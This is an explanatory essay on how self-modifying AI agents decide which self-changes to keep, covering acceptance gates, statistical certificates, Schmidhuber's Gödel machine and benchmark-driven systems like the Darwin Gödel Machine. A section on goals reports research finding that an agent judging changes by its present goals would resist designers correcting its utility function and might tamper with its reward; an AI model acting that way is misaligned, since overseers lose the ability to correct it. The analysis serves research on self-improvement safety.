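# Verifying that a self-modifying AI agent's changes are improvements: tests, proofs and expected future utility

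## What has to be checked before an agent changes itself

A self-modifying AI agent is a program that can change its own code, neural network weights, prompts, tools, or method of finding further changes. Many such agents run on a large language model with fixed weights and change only the software around it. A change can improve the agent, damage it or make no difference, and later changes build on the ones the agent keeps. It therefore needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep.

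The rule for accepting a change can depend on whether the new version passes a given set of tests, or on whether adopting it will raise expected future utility, meaning the average value of everything that may follow, including the effect of this change on later changes. The first question is easy to answer by running the tests, but no program can answer the second correctly in every case. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines improvement relative to an evaluator that determines what "better" means, so the choice of question is part of the definition.

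### The loop and its gate

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) divides self-improvement among a solver that does the tasks, a proposer that suggests changes and a gate that accepts or rejects them. The version of the solver now in use is the incumbent. In each round, the proposer uses the record of earlier rounds to produce a candidate, and the gate compares it with the incumbent. The candidate replaces the incumbent only if the gate accepts it.

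*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) gives the everyday example of an airline's customer-service agent whose logs show it cancelling bookings without asking the customer. The proposer adds an instruction to the agent's prompt to confirm with the customer before cancelling, a second language model approves the edit, and the new prompt goes live with no human author.

A gate can fail by accepting bad changes or by rejecting good ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines a standard for each failure, using J(p) for the true worth of agent p, whether or not anyone can compute it. A gate is sound if J(q) is greater than J(p) whenever it accepts candidate q in place of p. It is complete if it accepts q whenever J(q) is greater than J(p). Either standard is trivial to meet alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that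 accepts everything is complete.

Common gates, the tests that decide whether to accept a change, often accept changes that aren't improvements. The simplest gate accepts any candidate that scores higher than the current agent on a fixed set of validation tasks. Gao and colleagues tested this gate on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two language models. On average, 45.59% of the changes it accepted were no better than the current agent. Their statistical gate reduced that share to 2.78%. The simple gate makes these errors because scores on a small sample of tasks are noisy, and because a system that proposes changes after repeatedly seeing results from the same tasks starts to overfit to them.

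Whether a gate is sound also depends on J. A gate can be sound for the average score on one kind of task and unsound for expected future utility, so a higher score doesn't establish what has improved. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) separates three claims that people tend to confuse: that an agent finds acceptable solutions with less work, that it can reach solutions its old interface ruled out, and that its way of choosing successors picks versions that do better in deployment. Lu's experiment used a search procedure that repairs small logic programs with eight inputs. When the checker returned an input on which each failed attempt went wrong, the procedure needed an average of 10.42 calls to the checker instead of 1,094, but it could still reach only the same 2,187 repairs. Permission to edit more parts of the program raised the number of reachable repairs from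 81 to 2,187. Either kind of change could raise a benchmark score without showing that the agent will do better in deployment.

### Two meanings of "oracle"

The gate's oracle is whatever supplies its answer. The term has two technical histories, one of them in software testing, where an oracle is the source of right answers. A tester who runs a program on some input needs to know what the output should have been. A specification, an older version of the program or a person may supply it, but often nothing does. Testers call this the oracle problem, and *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites a 2014 survey of it by Barr and colleagues.

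In the theory of computation an oracle is an idealised device, due to Alan Turing, that answers every instance of some fixed question correctly, even if no program could. A halting oracle, for example, tells whether any given program ever stops. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents that revise themselves and proves that revision alone does not extend what they can decide. However often an agent rewrites its solver and its own improver, a single program with access to the same oracle could simulate the whole history of rewrites and reach the same answers. (Writers on AI safety also use "oracle" for an AI system that only answers questions, which is a separate matter.)

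Both senses of "oracle" apply to a gate, because a unit test and a halting oracle each return a verdict. They differ in strength, meaning how hard a question they can decide correctly. Computability separates some oracles but not all. A learned judge and a test suite are both ordinary programs, and they differ in how much their verdicts guarantee.

### A scale of oracles

| Oracle | Question answered | Cost | What a "yes" guarantees |
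|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | Does the model that made the change rate it highly? | Almost nothing | Only that the model rated it highly |
| Learned judge | Does a model trained or prompted to grade approve the change? | A few model calls, plus the work of measuring the judge against a trusted reference | Nothing by itself; a known error rate on similar cases, if someone has measured it |
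| Unit tests | Does the program give the right output on these inputs? | One run of the test suite | Right output on those inputs |
| Benchmark | Does the candidate score higher on this set of tasks? | A run of the agent on every task | A higher observed score on those tasks, luck included |
| Statistical certificate | Is the candidate's average score over a stated distribution of tasks higher than the incumbent's? | Hundreds to tens of thousands of fresh paired runs | At most a preset probability of accepting a change that does not raise that average |
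| Proof of a stated property | Does the change satisfy this formal specification? | Writing the specification and finding the proof; checking the proof is cheap | The property holds in every case the specification covers |
| Proof of higher expected future utility | Will adopting the change now yield more than keeping the incumbent? | A formal model of the agent, its hardware, its environment and its utility, then a proof search that may never end | Adoption is the better choice, later changes included, if the model is right |

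The judge's error rate has to be measured, because a faulty judge can appear to work. Wang and Qi used 80 recorded conversations to compare a language-model judge with a program that inspects the final state of the airline's database. The judge approved 10% of the failures and rejected 21% of the successes. Its agreement with the program was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a judge that approves everything scores 0. These figures rest on few cases, and all four wrong approvals came from a single task. On the platform Wang and Qi built, another judge graded the diversity of training data. In 9 of 37 configurations, it returned the same score however lopsided the data was, and it reported no error.

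For a statistical certificate the cost depends on the size of the gain. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give a number of paired runs that is enough for one standard test, with scores between 0 and 1:

n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here μ is the true gain, α the allowed chance of accepting a change that is no improvement, and β the chance of missing a real improvement. With α at 5% and β at 20%, detecting a gain of ten percentage points takes about 1,800 paired runs, and detecting a gain of two points takes about 45,000. Sharper tests can use fewer runs, but the number still rises steeply as gains shrink. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, on settings for a numerical integration routine, certificates took about 8.9 times as many evaluations as a quick screening test.

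Chen and colleagues arrange similar signals in a "verification hierarchy" of four levels. From top to bottom, these are formal verifiers, such as proof checkers and type systems; feedback from execution, which includes tests, compilers and benchmarks; learned judges; and the model's own confidence and the consistency of its answers. The table makes two distinctions that the hierarchy does not. Unit tests, benchmarks and statistical certificates all draw on execution, but only the certificate allows for luck in a controlled way. A proof checker could in principle verify both "this program never writes outside its own directory" and "adopting this program raises expected future utility", so the hierarchy puts both on its top level, although the second is far harder to state and prove. The survey's claim that a system with a formal verifier can iterate indefinitely without accepting a false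 improvement therefore holds only if the theorem proved states the improvement that is wanted. Chen and colleagues partly allow for this when they write that the hierarchy ranks signals for a given target and cannot choose the target.

Their main empirical claim is that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement tracks the hierarchy, which they call "a qualitative pattern", "not a measured law". They cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as evidence. Both evolve programs against an automatic scorer, and they have produced new mathematical constructions and faster computing kernels. Automated scientists, by contrast, write fluent papers whose claims often fail an audit. They also report the Mirror Loop experiment, in which models went through ten rounds of self-criticism with no outside feedback. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, and a single verification step in the third round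 restarted the process.

The pattern is plausible, but the survey cannot isolate its cause. Strong checks exist mainly for code and mathematics, where experiments are also easier to run and gains easiest to demonstrate. Wang and Qi came closer to a controlled test. They weakened a reliable check by randomly flipping its verdicts, then used it to choose among eight candidate prompts. The loss in the share of tasks solved from choosing badly rose from zero with the intact check to 0.067 with a check no better than chance. The trend was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant with 20 test tasks, and they estimate that settling it would take about 220.

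### Two changes that pass the same tests

The choice of oracle can determine which change an agent accepts. In an invented example, an agent that solves 45% of its tasks has two candidate changes, and both pass the same regression tests, which check that old functions still work. Change A brings the agent to 60% at once but tangles the code so badly that later changes add little, and A's descendants stall at 62%. Change B brings the agent only to 50% but gives it better tools for editing itself, and B's descendants reach 70%.

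Both changes pass the regression tests, which cannot rank them. A proof of a stated property, such as never writing outside a given directory, cannot rank them either if both have the property. On a benchmark, both changes beat the incumbent, but A scores ten points higher than B, so A ends up installed whichever is proposed first. A statistical certificate also favours A, with more confidence. By the formula above, with the same error rates, certifying A's gain of 15 points takes about 800 paired runs, while certifying B's gain of 5 points takes about 7,200. A gate limited to 1,000 runs would therefore accept A and probably reject B. The model's own confidence or a learned judge could favour either change, and their approval would not show whether the choice was good.

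Only a proof of higher expected future utility favors B, and only if the agent runs for long enough. If each round's score counts as that round's utility, and both lines of descent reach their ceilings after ten rounds, A is then 100 points ahead in total. B gains 8 points on A in every later round and overtakes it in the 23rd. For an agent that will run for only 20 rounds, A is the better change. If the agent can prove nothing about either line of descent, a gate that requires proof accepts neither change and the agent stays at 45%.

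*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes the same conflict in general terms as the utility-learning tension, in which an edit can raise utility on the evidence at hand while weakening the conditions for later learning. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), is meant to account for this by guiding its search with a score for an agent's whole line of descent. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume the opposite, that a coding agent that scores higher on coding benchmarks will also be better at modifying itself. Their system has some protection if this assumption fails, because it keeps an archive of every working version, where B would survive alongside A.

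*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 26 studies that claim to have produced a better improver and found that only 4 compare an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point on the same budget. In one of these, MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to a system's score, and the updated improver added 7.2 points to the same system's score.

### Four views of what to demand

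In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) would let an agent rewrite itself only after it has proved that the rewrite yields more expected utility than carrying on unchanged. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice and rely on benchmark results instead. Wu and colleagues also rely on measured scores but require a statistical certificate that limits the risk of adopting a change that only looked like an improvement. Others would restrict what an agent may change and prove narrower properties of the changes still allowed. Moser and colleagues include restricted update languages among the measures that a reliable gate needs.

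## The case for requiring a proof of higher future utility

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine sets the most demanding standard of the four, because it requires a proof of higher expected utility before it changes any part of its software. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements about their own provability. The machine's proofs are similarly self-referential, because they concern the program that searches for them.

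The software begins with two parts that share the computer's time. A solver interacts with the environment and can be any learning algorithm, even a poor one. A proof searcher looks for rewrites and for proofs that they are worth making, so it both proposes changes and determines which are accepted.

### What the axioms describe

A proof about the machine's future needs premises about everything that affects that future. Schmidhuber supplies them as six groups of axioms in the initial software:

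- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory from one cycle to the next.
- Reward axioms set the cost of each instruction and each physical action, and specify which inputs count as reward or punishment.
- Environment axioms limit how the world may respond to the machine's outputs. They can be as weak as the assumption that the world follows some computable probability distribution, or as strong as a complete deterministic model.
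- Uncertainty axioms supply ordinary probability theory and arithmetic, together with rules for handling strings of symbols.
- Initial-state axioms give the contents of memory at the start, including the machine's own software.
- Utility axioms define the goal.

The machine can hold a full description of its own software without circularity, because a program can contain the means of printing its own text. The typical goal is the expected sum of all rewards still to come:

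u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env the state of its environment, r(t) the reward at the present cycle t, and T the last cycle of the machine's life. E_μ is the average under μ, a probability distribution that the environment axioms allow. Time spent on computation, such as proof search, lowers this sum if the machine could have earned reward in that time. A designer can substitute another formal goal, such as maximizing the worst-case result.

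### The search and the target theorem

The searcher runs programs that Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each one builds a proof line by line using a few instructions. One instruction appends an axiom, another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines, and a third records part of the computer's current memory as an observed fact. Another stores a candidate rewrite, a program named switchprog. No instruction can add an incorrect line, so even a badly designed proof technique cannot get an invalid proof accepted.

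The searcher assigns each technique w an initial probability P(w), higher for shorter techniques, and works in phases with increasing time limits. Within a phase, more probable techniques get more time. If some technique would find a proof in f steps, the whole search needs at most a small multiple of f / P(w) steps. The factor 1/P(w) does not grow with the difficulty of the proof, but it can be very large, about 1.1 trillion for a technique of ten instructions from a set of 16. Schmidhuber responds that the machine can also rewrite the searcher, once it can prove that a faster one is worth having.

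A technique succeeds when the last line of its proof has the form of the target theorem:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1 at cycle t₁, the machine runs switchprog, and if it is 0, the present software keeps running. Cycle t₁ lies in the future because checking takes time. An instruction named check confirms that the theorem has the right form and that enough time remains, sets the switchbit to 1, waits for t₁ to pass and hands control to switchprog. Switchprog may then overwrite everything, including the proof searcher, except a few parts the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

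### Why an accepted rewrite is globally optimal

A machine that adopts the first rewrite it can justify might seem greedy, since a better rewrite could turn up later. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem rules this out by looking at what the two sides of the inequality contain:

1. At cycle t₁ the machine can run the candidate or leave its software as it is.
2. If it leaves the software as it is, the searcher keeps running. The expected utility of this option therefore includes every later rewrite that the searcher would find and adopt, along with the cost of the delay.
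3. The target theorem places the candidate above that whole amount.
4. If the theorem is true, adopting the candidate now is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

The candidate's expected utility also covers the rest of the machine's life, including every later rewrite that the new software would lead to, directly or indirectly. One proof therefore covers every level of self-improvement, and the machine needs no separate check for changes to how it makes changes.

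In the previous section's invented example, change A lifts the agent quickly to 62%, and change B lifts it slowly to 70%. Suppose the agent has 50 rounds left, the searcher finds A first, and A's tangled code would rule out B for good. If the searcher needs two more rounds to justify B, waiting yields 170 points more over the 50 rounds than adopting A, even though the agent stays at 45% while it waits. The target theorem for A is then false, so a machine whose axioms are true cannot prove it. If the searcher needs nine more rounds, waiting yields 5 points less than adopting A, and A becomes the right choice.

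"Globally optimal" therefore means optimal relative to the present searcher, the utility function and the axioms. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be wrong about how real customers behave, and a valid proof from them can then justify a harmful rewrite. The comparison also leaves out good rewrites whose value cannot be proved from the axioms, since the searcher would never adopt them. In an account for general readers, Schmidhuber accepts that no Gödel machine can overcome the limits of computation and of theorem proving.

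A relaxed version of the theorem replaces "greater than" with "at least as great as". The machine may then adopt a rewrite once it has proved that the rewrite will not lower expected future utility.

### Present goals and future selves

A machine that can rewrite all of its own code can also rewrite its goals, so it matters which utility function the proof uses. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

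Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions, each of which sums expected utility over future steps, discounted by a factor γ per step. A hedonistic agent evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function and assumes its current policy will keep choosing its actions. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts the actions its modified self would take.

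To illustrate the difference, suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent earns an average reward of 0.6 per move now and 0.1 per move once it has no reason to win.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy that chooses future moves in the prediction | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present | 60 | 100 | Changes it |
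| Ignorant | Present | Present | 60 | 60 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 60 | 10 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove that these agents make the same choices in general. For the hedonistic agent, a utility function that always returns 1 yields 1/(1 − γ), the highest value possible, so changing the goal is always optimal. For the ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in a self-modification have equal value, so nothing stops it from damaging itself by accident. The proof for the realistic agent is by induction. Suppose its policy at some step is optimal by the original utility function. If a successor would act worse after some possible observation, the action that installs it has a lower value, so an optimal policy will not choose that action. The next policy is therefore also optimal, and the argument repeats. The proof covers only situations that the agent's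 own actions lead to, and it assumes that the agent knows what each self-modification would do.

The Gödel machine is realistic in this sense because both sides of its target theorem use the present utility function, and the side for the candidate describes how the rewritten machine would behave. Schmidhuber allows the machine to change its utility function only if it can prove that the change is better according to the old one. A gate that judged each candidate by the candidate's own utility function would approve the chess agent's new goal.

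Judging changes by present goals is a problem if those goals are wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct its utility function. If it is still learning what to value, it may modify itself to stop learning, and it may drop exploration that lowers expected utility. Their theorem also does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the chessboard program to receive rewards without winning. Schmidhuber's formula has the same gap because it adds up reward inputs. He notes that when reward comes from endlessly repeating one action that stimulates a pleasure centre, the machine may delete its own proof searcher, and the proof behind that rewrite could be valid.

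### What a proof offers that a test does not

Schmidhuber's best argument for requiring a proof is that an agent that tested one candidate in full would have no time left to use the result, because the value of a way of behaving over a whole life is known only when that life ends. With a proof, the agent can predict the outcome without living through it. This matters most for changes that mainly affect later self-improvement, such as B in the example, because their benefits arrive long after the end of any test the agent has time to run.

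His earlier method, the success-story algorithm, used empirical tests instead of proofs. It let a learner modify itself, measured reward over the learner's life, and from time to time undid modifications that had not been followed by a lasting acceleration in reward. A bad modification could therefore do damage until the next check, and if it disabled the agent, the agent could not restore its earlier version.

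Requiring a proof also rules out changes that only look good, like many of those that the simple validation gate accepted in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A proof can use a lucky score as an observation, but the score cannot replace the target theorem, and the probability axioms determine how much it counts as evidence. If its axioms were true and the theorem required a strict inequality, a Gödel machine would accept only changes that raise expected utility. An accepted change can still turn out badly, because expected utility is an average over possible outcomes.

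### The missing proofs

No one appears to have produced a proof of this kind for a complex learning system. Wu and colleagues say this is difficult because people evaluate such systems through noisy observations. To justify adding one instruction to the prompt of the airline agent from the previous section, for example, the axioms would have to cover what customers will ask, how a language model with billions of weights will respond, and how the edit will affect every later edit.

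Schmidhuber anticipated the objection that formal proof does not suit an uncertain world. He replies that probability theory is itself formal, and that machine learning researchers routinely prove properties of methods that deal with chance. This shows that the target theorem can be stated, but it does not supply true axioms about the environment that are strong enough to prove it. The researchers he mentions choose their assumptions to make a theorem possible, whereas a deployed agent's axioms must fit the environment it is actually in.

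He also points out that the machine only has to determine which utility is higher, not calculate either one. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher and takes negligible time to install, it may be easy to prove that the rewrite is better without calculating the exact gain. In another of his examples, the machine starts with a general learning method that needs a very long set-up phase, in a world where pressing a lever always brings the maximum reward. A short proof shows that it should abandon the set-up and press the lever. These examples are convincing for changes whose benefit follows almost directly from their description, such as faster code with the same behaviour. But most changes to a language-model agent are meant to alter its behaviour, and their benefit depends on the tasks it later receives.

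Better proof search helps with part of the problem. By 2006 Schmidhuber could cite the four-colour theorem, whose proof relies heavily on computation. Researchers now build automated provers for Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) applies this approach to practical software. Such provers could make it easier to show that a faster subroutine matches the old one. However, they start from a formal statement, and a proof about an agent's future also needs a formal account of its environment that someone has reason to believe, which a stronger prover cannot supply.

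Schmidhuber's last reply is that humans face the same limits, so if nobody can prove that a rewrite is useful, people cannot do much better than the machine. This holds if people also need a proof before making a change, but engineers usually adopt changes on weaker evidence, and many of those changes work. The comparison with humans therefore does not justify requiring a proof instead of accepting measured results.

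Michael Zhang, in notes from his doctoral studies at Toronto, argues that if a Gödel machine would amount to general intelligence, then building one must be as hard as building general intelligence, and almost all of the difficulty lies in the proof searcher. His argument applies to a useful machine. The basic design needs only a simple searcher, but an agent with that searcher may never change its original software.

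### Attempts to build the machine

In 2006 Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that practical implementations did not yet exist and would probably need a careful choice of axioms and proof searcher. The best-documented attempt came from his group at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Muehlhauser interviewed the researcher building it.

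Steunebrink had written Sleight, a system that compiles Scheme programs and runs them on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. A running Sleight program can inspect and change its own code and variables and those of other programs. The virtual machine divides its work into tiny blocks and can be interrupted between any two, so a program on an ordinary desktop computer had about 50 million opportunities per second to inspect itself. A faulty program could cripple itself but not crash the virtual machine. Sleight could also schedule several processes, as the solver and the searcher require.

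Steunebrink considered the technical problem of letting a program inspect itself at any moment solved, but not the problem of having it reason about itself. At the time of his interview with Muehlhauser, he was still encoding the rules by which Sleight runs programs, so that a program running in Sleight could reason about them. He said Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, might be an obstacle. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work, because they usually assume that the facts stay fixed during a proof, whereas here the prover would be reasoning about a running program that contained the prover.

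The attempt produced a platform for self-modifying code and left the proofs for later. Steunebrink was not optimistic that someone could program an "ultimate algorithm", start it and wait. He expected people would have to spend time with a growing system, test it occasionally and correct it, and he was working on a different architecture with that in mind.

### A claim of equivalence from 2026

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, approach the machine through Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any procedure f that always finishes and turns one program's text into another's, the theorem guarantees a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does, so e can in effect work with its own source code.

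They use this to construct an "introspective self-improvement program", which reads its own source, simulates itself for at most T steps, evaluates the simulation and writes a successor. They then prove that a version of it is equivalent to the Gödel machine and inherits the global optimality theorem. Two systems are equivalent in their sense if they start with the same code, go through the same sequence of rewrites, and give the same outputs for the same inputs between rewrites.

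The proof depends on the components they choose for that version. They replace the general evaluator with one that accepts a rewrite only if the simulation contains a valid proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem. They also replace the general modifier with Schmidhuber's proof searcher, and add his axioms and utility function. In the proof, the two acceptance rules are equal by definition. The result shows that Kleene's theorem offers another way to arrange a Gödel machine's parts, but it doesn't make the hard part, finding the proofs, any easier.

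Self-simulation without those additions does not make an agent optimal. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang write that an introspective self-improver "inevitably forfeits global optimality" and approaches it only as T grows without limit. But their optimality theorem holds for any T. The two statements are compatible only if the first is about programs that evaluate a rewrite using a limited simulation and the second is about programs that require a proof.

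Their definition of equivalence also leaves out running time. A simulated machine can make the same rewrites in the same order but later than the original would. Delay reduces utility under the Gödel machine's utility function, and the target theorem refers to a particular cycle. A proof about the original machine therefore applies to a slower simulation only if the axioms describe the simulation's speed.

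The paper does not show that present language models meet its conditions. In the experiments it reviews, models show what it calls "quasi-introspection", partial self-knowledge without full access to their own workings. It also finds that practical self-improving systems have replaced proof with statistical estimates and benchmark scores. An agent that edits its prompts and keeps the edits that score well has neither the axioms nor the proof requirement, so the optimality theorem does not apply to it.

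## The case for accepting changes that pass tests

Zhang and colleagues defend using test scores instead of proof with the example of a coding agent that gains a new tool, such as one for running tests. The tool's effect depends on the language model's training and on the task, so even a tool that looks certain to help may hinder the agent in some setups. No one can derive that effect from the source code, but running the new version on 60 programming tasks gives an estimate for about $350.

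Supporters of accepting changes that pass tests also appeal to biological evolution, in which mutations are not checked in advance and selection keeps the ones that work. A system that generates many variants and selects among them can find changes that no one could have proved beforehand to be improvements. This works if good variants turn up often enough and the tests can detect them.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

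The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a Python program that wraps a language model with fixed weights. The agent has a tool for running shell commands and an editor that can only view or overwrite whole files. This agent is the first entry in an archive, and the system generates one new agent in each of 80 iterations.

Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to a weight w:

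w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

α is the share of tasks the agent solved, and n is the number of its working children, meaning those that can still edit code. The first factor increases with the agent's score, and the second decreases as it has more working children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become the parent. Every agent has some chance of selection unless its score is perfect.

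Next, a second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the hidden tests for that task, and describes one general improvement. The parent implements it in its own code, which produces a child. Since o1 sees the hidden tests, it could in principle pass on answers, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

The child then goes through a staged evaluation. In the main experiment, the tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. The child first attempts 10 tasks to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. Only a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best agents in the archive goes on to another 140. Staging saves money on weak candidates but makes their scores less precise.

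The archive admits any child that compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent or the best agent so far. About half of the children (51.3%) could still edit code. The system uses scores later, to choose parents and to pick the best agent at the end.

### Scores and ablations

Over the 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on the SWE-bench subset. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search. A human engineer might have made the same changes. Agents gained an editor that can show selected lines and replace a given piece of text, and a workflow that makes several attempts at a task and has another model choose the best.

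Zhang and colleagues also ran ablations, versions of the system with one part missing or simplified:

| Version | Who edits what | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any agent in the archive can edit itself | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy choice | Only the best-scoring agent edits itself | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed editor | The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | The latest working agent edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |

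Without an archive, the system had to build on every working child, good or bad, and it gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. The greedy version, which could go back to its best agent, recovered most of the improvement. Also branching from weaker agents added about 10 points on SWE-bench. In the full run, scores fell from parent to child twice in the best agent's lineage, at iterations 4 and 56. A rule that accepted only higher scores would have rejected both changes.

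The comparison is less reliable than it appears in the table. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions with a fixed editor or no archive cost about $10,000 each. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the ablations have no repeat runs. Selection probably inflated the best agent's score too. That agent solved 38.0% of the tasks on a subset of Polyglot but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent stayed at about 14%.

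Some of the gains carried over to other models. The search on SWE-bench had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced it, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The search on Polyglot had used OpenAI's o3-mini. When either Claude model replaced it, the evolved agent scored only about one point higher than the starting agent.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent and AlphaEvolve

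*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) reports that its agent's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, while the time per problem fell slightly. The agent always builds on its best version so far, the policy that Zhang and colleagues imitated in their greedy ablation. The two systems' final scores are close, but they come from different tasks, so they don't show which policy is better. The agent also had trouble thinking of new and feasible changes, and a poor early suggestion could hold back the rest of a run.

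Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve selects among programs that solve an outside problem, not among versions of its own code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model mutates some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, typically provided by the user, scores the results. Only top-ranked correct programs go back into the database, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix-multiplication kernels among AlphaEvolve's targets.

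The evaluator can check a kernel's output and time its run, so it measures what the user wants to improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding benchmarks measure skill at self-improvement only indirectly.

A direct evaluator can still be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The method does not depend on one company's closed system, since the open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

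### Results from 2026

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) began with an agent that already solved 68.3% of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, well above the final scores of the 2025 searches. Much of that difference presumably comes from a newer language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

Their system gives the agent better evidence for each edit. Earlier systems show the agent one failed attempt at one task. Theirs also lets the agent compare its own attempts at two tasks, or its attempt with one by an agent from another line of descent. After 24 self-edits and 200 task evaluations, the best agent solved 78.3% of the SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the record of an agent's descendants, reached 73.3% with the same starting point and budget.

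With 60 tasks, that five-point gap is three tasks and could easily be luck. The gap on Polyglot is harder to attribute to luck, because the new system rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine rose to 77.9%. Liu and colleagues caution that public benchmark material may overlap with the models' training data. They also found that the agent evolved by the Huxley-Gödel Machine on Polyglot did slightly worse than the starting agent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark.

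Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, use a stricter test for accepting changes than the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Their system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that does machine-learning engineering and similar work. A rewrite replaces the current agent only if it earns a higher average grade on data hidden from the agent, and every rewrite gets the same budget. In eight days the system accepted 7 of 99 rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. That is higher than the 0.749 scored by an agent that engineers at their company, Weco AI, had spent two years developing. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

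The highest of about 100 noisy grades is likely to overstate the winner's ability, so Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four benchmarks that played no part in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on all four. But the incumbent from step 47 did better than the final agent on two of them, so the two changes accepted later raised the grade without improving results on every benchmark. The human-engineered agent wrote all the rewrites in this run, so the gains so far are in research skill rather than in the skill of making rewrites.

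Gains look smaller in an experiment with more repeats. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, ran each method 12 times and scored the chosen agent on tasks not used in the search. Across two models and two benchmarks, their best method beat the starting agent by 4.3 to 7.8 points. Their agent was a prompt and a short loop that writes a solution, tests it and retries once, so there was less to improve than in a full coding agent. Even so, these results are probably the better guide to what to expect from a modest search.

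### Why a reliable check matters

Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, derives a condition under which such a loop should make progress. A generator produces attempts, a verifier scores them, and an updater uses the scores to change the agent. The verifier has the same function as the gate's oracle.

Chojecki treats the agent as a point in a space of adjustable numbers, such as a network's weights, with a true capability F at each point. Let g* be the gradient of F, which points in the direction where capability rises fastest. The agent cannot see g*, and its actual update is

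ĝ = ρg* + ξ_G + ξ_V + b

Here ρ measures how well the verifier's scores agree with true capability, ξ_G and ξ_V are random errors from the generator and the verifier, and b is a systematic error. The agent moves a distance proportional to a step size η. The expected benefit of moving along g* grows in proportion to η. The possible loss from overshooting and from random errors grows with η², at a rate that depends on L, the maximum curvature of F. If b is negligible and the random errors are unrelated to g* and to each other, a small step raises expected capability whenever

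ρ > (ηL/2) · (ρ² + 1/SNR_G + 1/SNR_V)

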